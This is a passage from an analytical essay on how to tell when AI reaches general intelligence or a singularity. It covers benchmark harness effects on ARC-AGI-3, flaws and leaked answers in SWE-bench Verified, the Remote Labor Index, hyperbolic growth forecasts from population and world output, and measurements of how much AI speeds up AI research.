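OpenAI thought that its score of 7.78 per cent reflected the test software as much as the model. This software, often called a harness, controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per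 cent when the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. ARC Prize replied that identical conditions keep comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reports.

ARC Prize has since adopted both methods and labels them separately. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives the model's best scores as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for basing its talk of an AGI era on the higher figure. The 62.7 per cent is the right score to compare with GPT-5.6's official 7.8 per cent, and it is still an enormous gain in two months.

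The same split between set-ups appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the adapted set-up and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. The choice of set-up also affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up with 79 per cent, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts that month. But the best result that ARC Prize lists for Claude Fable 5.2 is 97.72 per cent, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent.

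Suppose two people had bet in March that GPT-6.2 Astra's generation of models would reach 90 per cent by December, without mentioning the harness. Both could now claim to have won. Other conditions matter nearly as much:

- **Effort.** On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning its testers allowed.
- **Computing power.** *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in a competition that limited entrants to one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection.
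- **The human comparison.** People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games, because most people waste moves.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for judging whether AI has matched people, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. Whoever sets a criterion has to specify which harness it uses before the results come in.

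The adapted results also refuted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but declines to call the model AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees on both points and expects the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

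ARC Prize offered a general criterion in 2024, which is that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. The criterion explains why ARC Prize keeps replacing its tests, but it is hard to apply, since a failure to find such tasks might only mean that the designers ran out of ideas. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which are not easy for regular people either. Easy tasks that AI fails may still exist outside puzzle games. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, which most human assistants can do.

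### Errors in both directions

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to show whether AI could do a programmer's work. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 real bugs from 12 open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and writes a fix, then automatic tests that the model cannot see check whether the fix works. Leading developers regularly quoted their scores, the highest of which was 80.9 per cent.

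In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs that did not use a particular function name, though the problem description never mentioned that name. Others required repairs to faults that the description did not mention.

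OpenAI also found that three leading models (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) could recall details of some problems or their official solutions. The problems came from public websites, which AI developers use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software.

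Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody can tell how far a given score is from a model's true ability. The audit found about 82 bad problems, or 16 per cent of the set. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers could therefore expect to score about 84 per cent at most. A score of 95 per cent would have been better evidence of memorisation than of skill, and a threshold set there would have rewarded memorisation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

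The coding benchmark tracked a real improvement in coding ability for a while, then could no longer measure it. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the reasoning models that arrived from late 2024 with making coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete jobs that clients pay freelancers to do. It uses 240 finished projects, bought mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

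In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the figure it gave for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

That is fast, but paid work is still harder to make obsolete as a test than most benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, and nobody can find the briefs through a search engine. People judge each piece of work as a whole, so a developer can't train a model to satisfy a hidden grading program, as they could with SWE-bench. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still be unprofessional. Two evaluators agree more than 94 per cent of the time, so their judgement is not hopelessly subjective. Clients also post new jobs every day, so new material never runs out.

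If two equally good freelancers did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, so a score of 100 per cent would be well above human parity. An agent at 41.3 per cent may therefore be closer to an ordinary professional than it appears. But every project counts equally in the score, even though the median price is $200 and the average is $633. An agent that succeeds mainly on cheap projects would earn much less than 41.3 per cent of the money.

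The index also leaves out a lot of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical jobs, jobs whose results take time to appear, and jobs that require talking to a client or working with other people. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Freelancers can ask a client to clarify a brief, but the index doesn't test whether an agent would know when to ask. If Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra holds generally, the excluded jobs may be the ones where AI does worst.

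### An open problem in mathematics

Unsolved problems have an advantage as tests because no developer can train a model on an answer nobody has found. Live Science reports that Musk pointed to previously unsolved mathematics problems when he declared that the singularity had begun.

One of the problems that AI solved in 2026 was the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had posed in the 1970s. It concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which removing any single line never cuts the network into more pieces. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. The statement is simple, but it remained unproved until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved it.

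In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve this problem, which generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, but it played unfamiliar games worse than an ordinary member of the public. It scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses simple puzzle games that a person who solved the problem could surely learn. The harness accounted for part of the low score, but even with better settings the model reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average tester. Chalmers had warned that machines can have one ability without others that accompany it in people.

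The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* suggests a reason, arguing that current reasoning models do well wherever they have enough background knowledge of the field and something can check exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. A game without instructions gives the model no relevant knowledge and leaves it to work out what counts as success.

This explanation fits the July results better than those from September, when GPT-6 Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The gap between mathematics and unfamiliar games closed within two months, at least on the adapted set-up, so a model's weakness outside mathematics may be temporary.

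A solved conjecture is also limited as evidence because developers choose which successes to announce, and outsiders rarely learn how many problems a model failed to solve. Testing a model on a list of open problems fixed in advance, with a deadline and a count of every attempt, would show how broad its mathematical ability is, but not whether it could run a business or understand a vague request.

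### Poor proxies or real stages

One reading of this history is that the tests were poor proxies, because developers learned to pass them without building the general ability they were meant to detect. Another is that the transition to general AI is gradual, and each pass marked a real part of it. Sceptics can use the first reading to dismiss any result, and enthusiasts can use the second to count any result as progress, so it helps to ask what we would expect to observe if each were true.

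If the tests were poor proxies, a high score on one should be a weak predictor of the score on the next. The ARC results partly support this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5 per cent on the first version, and they scored 83.9 and 81.7 per cent on the second. On the third, ARC Prize lists 72.44 per cent for Claude and 2.55 per cent for Inkling. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap. But GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5 and 95 per cent on the second version, then 7.8 and 62.7 per cent on the third, where both used the standard harness.

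If passing the earlier thresholds marked real stages of progress, AI systems should also have improved at work that developers could not train them for in advance. The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that they did. Its projects are private and varied, people judge the results, and the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Training on puzzle grids and leaked software repairs would not produce that increase.

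The two readings are therefore compatible for most of these tests. Each test measured something real but narrower than its reputation suggested, so it is a bad criterion for AGI and a reasonable indicator of progress towards it. The five-minute Turing test is the worst of them, because a model passed it months before the best agents could complete one in thirty freelance projects.

To test further whether the gain was real, Mazeika and colleagues could buy another 230 projects and give them to Claude Fable 5.2 under the same conditions. A score near 41 per cent would mean that it was, and a score near 15 per cent would mean that much of it came from adaptation to the original set. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points, so only a larger drop would be evidence of adaptation. Testers could then give the new projects to a dozen other models and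 check whether their scores on the older tests predict their ranking.

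## Accelerating growth as a definition, and dates that could be checked

A growth-rate definition requires only a quantity whose growth keeps speeding itself up, not a list of tasks or a level of ability. Mathematically, this kind of growth can reach infinity on a particular date, and people have published several such dates, including 13 November 2026.

### When a growth curve reaches infinity

The standard model is a single equation:

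dI/dt = kIᵖ

Here I is the quantity that grows, such as machine intelligence, population or economic output, and dI/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k scales that speed, and the exponent p determines how strongly it depends on the current level of I. When p is 1, doubling I doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and I grows exponentially. When p is 2, doubling I quadruples the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate doubles. When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as I rises.

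Small differences in p eventually matter enormously. In this table, I starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

| p | I after 2 years | I after 10 years | I after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite at year 20 |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite since year 4 | Infinite since year 4 |

To find the date of infinity, divide both sides of the equation by Iᵖ and integrate, which means adding up all the small changes since the start. If I starts at 1 and p is above 1, the result is

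1/I^(p−1) = 1 − (p − 1)kt

The left side shrinks as I grows and is zero only if I is infinite. The right side reaches zero when t = 1/((p − 1)k). If k = 0.5, t is 20 years for p = 1.1 and four years for p = 1.5.

This can happen when doubling times shrink. When p is 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years, so I never reaches infinity. When p is 1.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. Although there are infinitely many doublings, together they take exactly four years.

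The same result has a form that is more useful for checking forecasts. If g is the current growth rate, then

years until infinity = 1/((p − 1)g)

Anyone who publishes a value of p and a date therefore commits to a growth rate for every year before that date. If p is 1.5 and I is forecast to become infinite in ten years, the growth rate of I must be 20 per cent a year now and 40 per cent a year in five years. Anyone can therefore start checking the forecast well before the final year.

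Very early on, though, ordinary measurement error could hide the difference between the curves. After two years, the curve for p = 1.1 is only about 5 per cent above the exponential, but after ten years it is seven times as high as the exponential.

### Weak and strong singularities

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes two events that people often conflate: a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. The weak version defines the singularity by capability, while the strong version is the extreme case of defining it by growth rate.

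Kendiukhov prefers the strong version because it avoids arguments about thresholds. If machine intelligence goes to infinity, it passes any level someone might choose. But he accepts that physical limits would prevent a real infinity, so nobody could observe a strong singularity or use it as a criterion. He treats the infinity as a sign of a coming change of regime, a reading he takes from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. Observers would have to look for the acceleration that comes before that change.

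Kendiukhov's model has two stages. At first, human engineers design AI. Their intelligence is fixed, so AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches the engineers, it takes over the design work, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its own intelligence, so p jumps from 1 to 2. For illustration, he measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and sets human intelligence at 100 times the starting machine level. The weak singularity then comes after about ten years and the strong one about 2.2 years later.

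A tenfold error in the estimate of human intelligence moves both dates by only about five years. The forecast is much more sensitive to p. If p rose to 1.1 instead of 2 when AI took over, with the same growth rate at that moment, the second stage would last nearly 22 years. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the trend under human designers can't be used to predict how growth will depend on the designer's intelligence after the handover. He suggests watching for a gradual change, because AI may start to speed up its own development before it fully matches people.

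He also describes a case in which growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, AI's intelligence follows a double exponential, the kind of curve on which Kurzweil based his date of 2045. This case would satisfy the growth-rate definition, and machines would overtake people, but there would be no strong singularity.

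### Estimating p from data

If p determines whether growth runs away, an obvious test is to measure it. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes measuring p from records that AI companies already keep, such as benchmark scores, computing power and electricity use. The basic method is to plot the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability, which gives a line with slope p.

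Jafari and colleagues would then test statistically whether p exceeds 1. If it does, and power or bandwidth limits are not holding growth back, they count this as evidence of a runaway. If it does not, and physical limits also cap the rate of improvement in the right way, they consider the system safe from infinite growth. They prove that growth at least as fast as kIᵖ, with a fixed p above 1, must reach infinity by the date the formula gives. They also prove that a cap on power rules out infinite growth if the rate of improvement rises no more than proportionally with capability.

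The mathematics is sound for a given measure of capability, but the estimate of p depends on the measure. Suppose I grows exponentially from 1 with k at 0.5, so p is exactly 1. A second laboratory tests the same systems and reports a different score, J = e^I, which always ranks them in the same order. J has 65 digits after ten years, but it never reaches infinity because it is finite whenever I is finite.

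The growth equation for J is dJ/dt = 0.5 × J × ln J, which is Kendiukhov's logarithmic case. On the second laboratory's plot, the slope at any moment is 1 + 1/I, which is 2 when I is 1, 1.5 when I is 2, and 1.1 when I is 10. Because the slope always exceeds 1, the test would falsely indicate a runaway if the data were precise enough. J's growth rate is 0.5 × I. Putting this rate and the slope into the formula for the years until infinity gives two years, whatever the value of I, so an analyst who repeated the estimate every year would get the same false alarm each time.

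Changing the zero of the scale can cause the opposite error. Suppose the true p is 1.1, so I reaches infinity in year 20, and the testers subtract 1 from every score to make the scale start at zero. The measured slope becomes 1.1 × (I − 1)/I, which stays below 1 until I reaches 11. For more than four years, the test would fail to detect that I is on course to reach infinity.

Jafari and colleagues write that their estimate of p does not depend on rescaling of this kind, but these examples contradict that. The scale they recommend also has a ceiling, because it is based on the logarithm of a model's error divided by the smallest possible error, and the error cannot fall below that minimum. The score can therefore never become infinite, even if p is well above 1 in the early data.

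Their theorem requires p to stay above 1 by a fixed margin at all higher levels, and J fails this condition because its slope sinks towards 1. But data can only cover the levels that systems have already reached, and a slope falling from 1.12 to 1.1 would look constant over a short period.

Analysts can easily disagree in this way about benchmark scores. If METR's time horizon doubles at a steady pace, p is 1 when they measure the horizon in hours and 0 when they use its logarithm. Either choice is acceptable, but analysts have to make it before they look at the results, and p means little without a ratio scale. The best-known dated forecasts use counts of people and dollars, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

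### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. N approaches infinity as τ approaches zero. This curve corresponds to a p of almost exactly 2 in the growth equation. It differed from the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and the three researchers gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The precise day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it is a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday.

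Von Foerster and colleagues had a serious reason to expect population growth to accelerate. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might find better ways to feed and protect itself. The forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper argued for controlling births, which would break that condition.

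The world population was a little over eight billion on 13 November 2026. The table compares the formula's figures with the approximate real population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Population by the formula | Real population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
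| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29% |

For over 30 years, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* describes population as still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. The difference is trivial because the actual and predicted curves cross at about that time.

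The formula required the population growth rate to keep rising and to pass 2.1 per cent by 1980. Instead, it peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and had halved by 2020. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen the forecast failing 13 years before the population itself fell behind. This probably explains why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Umpleby's title was accurate about the number of people, but the acceleration that the forecast depended on had already stopped by then.

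Refitting the curve can hide such a failure. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clear departure from the formula, but used a version that reaches infinity in about 2040. That version gives eight billion people for 2010, a billion too many. Johansen and Sornette had earlier found that 2030, 2040 and 2050 each fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well if they adjusted the exponent. The historical record therefore never determined the date as precisely as the 5.5-year margin implied.

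Yakovenko uses data up to 2023 and plots 1/N instead of N. On such a plot, growth with p = 2 is a straight line that falls to zero on the date when N would become infinite. He finds a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000 that would reach zero in 2030, but the data depart from it after 2000. This plot makes the fit look better than it is, because large differences between large populations become small differences in 1/N. His line gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. He also finds that this fast growth began only around 1700, so one curve doesn't describe the whole two thousand years.

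He replaces the infinity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast can at least be tested soon, but it comes from a formula he chose because it avoids infinity and fits the recent slowdown, not from a count of births and deaths.

The reason population departed from von Foerster's curve matters for other forecasts of runaway growth. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve as an approximation that becomes inaccurate as it approaches infinity. This inaccuracy can't be the whole explanation, because in the fuller equation the growth rate rises even faster with population, so the population would reach infinity sooner. The feedback itself had to change, and it did when people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. Johansen and Sornette's idea that an infinity signals a coming change of regime is partly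 right here, but the change was gradual and began 58 years before the predicted date.

### Five missing milestones

The date of a second forecast has passed. Kurzweil's 2005 book argues that change is accelerating, using a list of historical milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled from 13 sources. The list has 28 entries. It starts with the Big Bang and the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates together to about 1995.

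Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, calculates how much "complexity" each of the 28 milestones adds by assuming that all are equally important. The amount is then inversely proportional to the time until the next milestone, so a milestone followed by another after ten years adds ten times as much as one followed by another after a century. He fits an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the results. The logistic curve is S-shaped, with growth that speeds up, slows down and stops. The two fit about equally well, except that the exponential is too high at the latest point.

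They imply very different dates for the next milestones.

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis finds that none of the five milestones due by 2021 has appeared. He concludes that change is now near its fastest and will soon slow down.

The exponential forecast was even stronger than his count of five implies. He measures growth per milestone, not per year, and the milestones come closer and closer together, so in calendar time his forecast follows the growth equation with p = 2, as in von Foerster's curve. Each gap is 47 per cent as long as the one before, so all the remaining milestones, infinitely many of them, would have arrived by 2021 or 2022. That clearly did not happen. But Kurzweil expects 2045 and says that growth rates will stay finite, so the failure removes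 one piece of evidence for Kurzweil's forecast but does not refute it.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a milestone. Modis writes that recent decades have brought many small milestones but none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He may be right, but he did not set a rule in advance that would have let someone else reach the same answer. He also suggests that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology could be the milestone that the logistic curve predicts for 2033. If historians eventually date the AI milestone to 2023, the exponential curve will have been 14 years too early and the logistic curve ten years too late.

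Grouping events into one milestone makes this worse. Milestone 27 combines the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik, all dated to about 1950, and the next milestone is 45 years later. If Modis had separated the structure of DNA (1953) from Sputnik (1957), the four-year gap between them would have given DNA about 11 times the complexity that he assigns to the whole cluster. The peak of change would then have been in the 1950s.

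Lists of milestones would probably show some acceleration even if there had been none, because people remember recent events in more detail. An author who allows one entry for the origin of multicellular life may allow three for the twentieth century. Averaging 13 lists does not remove this bias if all 13 authors share it. Modis shows that dropping the cosmic or prehuman milestones hardly changes the fit, but this does not address the bias, since the human part of the list would have it too.

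In a fairer test, a panel would write down beforehand how important an event must be to be included and how close together two events must be to count as one. The panel would also apply the same rules to a past period, such as 1880 to 1910, without knowing which curve the result would support.

### World output and the year 2047

The strongest case for accelerating growth uses economic output, which does not depend on anyone's list of great events. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model is close to the growth equation but adds a term for steady gains or losses, as well as random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. His best estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value,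 the growth rate doubles each time output grows by a factor of about 3.5.

Projected forward from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ in the model. This figure assumes that the model has the right form, so it doesn't measure how likely infinite output is in the real economy. Roodman himself regards infinite output as impossible.

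His argument for taking the acceleration seriously comes from economic theory. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Investment is now four times as large and adds four units to each input, tripling each from two to six. Output rises ninefold, to 36. Many standard models avoid this acceleration only because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at rates set outside the model.

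A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objected that elaborate statistics are unnecessary, because simple algebra already leads to infinity if innovation drives growth and more people produce more innovation. That is a fair point about the explanation, but the random shocks in Roodman's model let him check how well it fits each period. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90 per cent of the paths simulated from earlier data, so even an accelerating curve does not fully account for the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies.

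The data are also not fully independent of von Foerster's. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a small, nearly constant income. The long acceleration in output is therefore largely the acceleration in population, which has ended. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. In rich countries, extra output no longer leads to more children. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. AI could restore the feedback if extra output paid for more machine researchers, but a curve fitted to human history cannot show when that will happen.

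Other models of the same history stay finite. Roodman describes one by the economist Ronald Lee, in which population and technology follow double exponentials that accelerate forever. In another, by Robin Hanson, history is a series of exponential stages, each much faster than the last. Hanson suggests that output in the next stage would double within days. That would be a singularity under almost any economic definition, but it would come as a sudden jump, so a smooth curve would be little help in predicting it.

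Roodman prefers to treat the prediction of infinite output as an indication of where growth is heading. Innovations take time to spread, which keeps output from becoming infinite but still allows it to become enormous. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up, simulated output explodes and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

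Growth rates can already test the date of 2047, as they could have tested von Foerster's. With p at 1.55, the smooth curve implies that world output should grow at nearly 7 per cent a year in 2020 and nearly 9 per cent in 2026. Even for a date of 2063, the late end of the range, growth should now be close to 5 per cent. Actual growth has been about 3 per cent in most recent years. If the curve keeps Roodman's p but starts from 3 per cent growth in 2026, output reaches infinity in about 2087. If growth is still 3 per cent in 2036, the same calculation will give 2097.

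## Measuring how far AI research improves AI

Runaway growth would show up in world output only after AI had changed the whole economy. Good's intelligence explosion would begin earlier, inside the companies that build AI, as each generation of machines helped to design the next. Finding out whether this is starting to happen requires measuring three things: the share of research tasks that AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. By late 2026, AI companies had published figures for the first, outsiders had made rough estimates of the second, and estimates of the third still depended mostly on economic models.

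### The share of research that AI does

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which estimates how often its agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, the success rate was 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

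These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't show that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23 per cent of all such tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) mentions OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what people delegate. Such changes could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents do well, or lower it if they delegate more ambitious tasks.

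The rates also leave out most of the work of deciding what to do. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

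OpenAI also asked its staff who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Infobae reports that some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This is a small set of recollections, but it offers evidence about where research ideas come from, which task success rates don't measure.

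Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. It also leaves out everything researchers do besides writing code.

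With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions in a footnote that this is not a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The results are still useful for comparing models, but they do not mean that Anthropic's own models train 52 times faster.

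Two other experiments tested research judgement. In the first, Anthropic asked agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

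In the second, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, if a researcher chose well four times out of five, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 29 per cent of the time, which would make it useful as an adviser but a poor replacement for the researcher.

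### Why research speeds up less than its tasks

Even near-complete automation leaves research waiting for the remaining tasks, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that the automated work took, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If 80 per cent of the work becomes instant and 20 per cent is unchanged, research runs five times faster at most. If AI does the 80 per cent only ten times faster, research runs about 3.6 times faster.

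The share has to be measured by time rather than by number of tasks. Suppose a project has eight tasks that take an hour each and two that take 16 hours each. Automating the eight short tasks removes 80 per cent of the tasks but only eight of the 40 hours, so the project runs 1.25 times as fast. This is a realistic problem because OpenAI's agents are better at shorter tasks. Anthropic already has a bottleneck of this kind, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

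Amdahl's law can also underestimate the gain, because it treats the mixture of work as fixed. When experiments become easy to set up, a team might run 20 versions of an idea instead of spending a week choosing the best one. People also start doing work that previously wasn't worth the effort. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that one engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Counting those as four years saved would exaggerate the gain, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

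In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic models, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies at least a twofold rise in each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before. In a simple model where coding is a third of research, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the output. If half of the new code is padding, output rises only 1.6 times.

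### Measured speed-ups

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial covered only 16 developers and 246 tasks, and the tools are now out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust later surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

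Repeating the trial has become harder because, as METR (2026) notes, many developers now run several agents at once. A developer who used to finish one task an hour might now work on four together and finish them all in two hours. Their output per hour has doubled, but because each task now takes two hours instead of one, timing tasks individually would make AI appear to slow them down.

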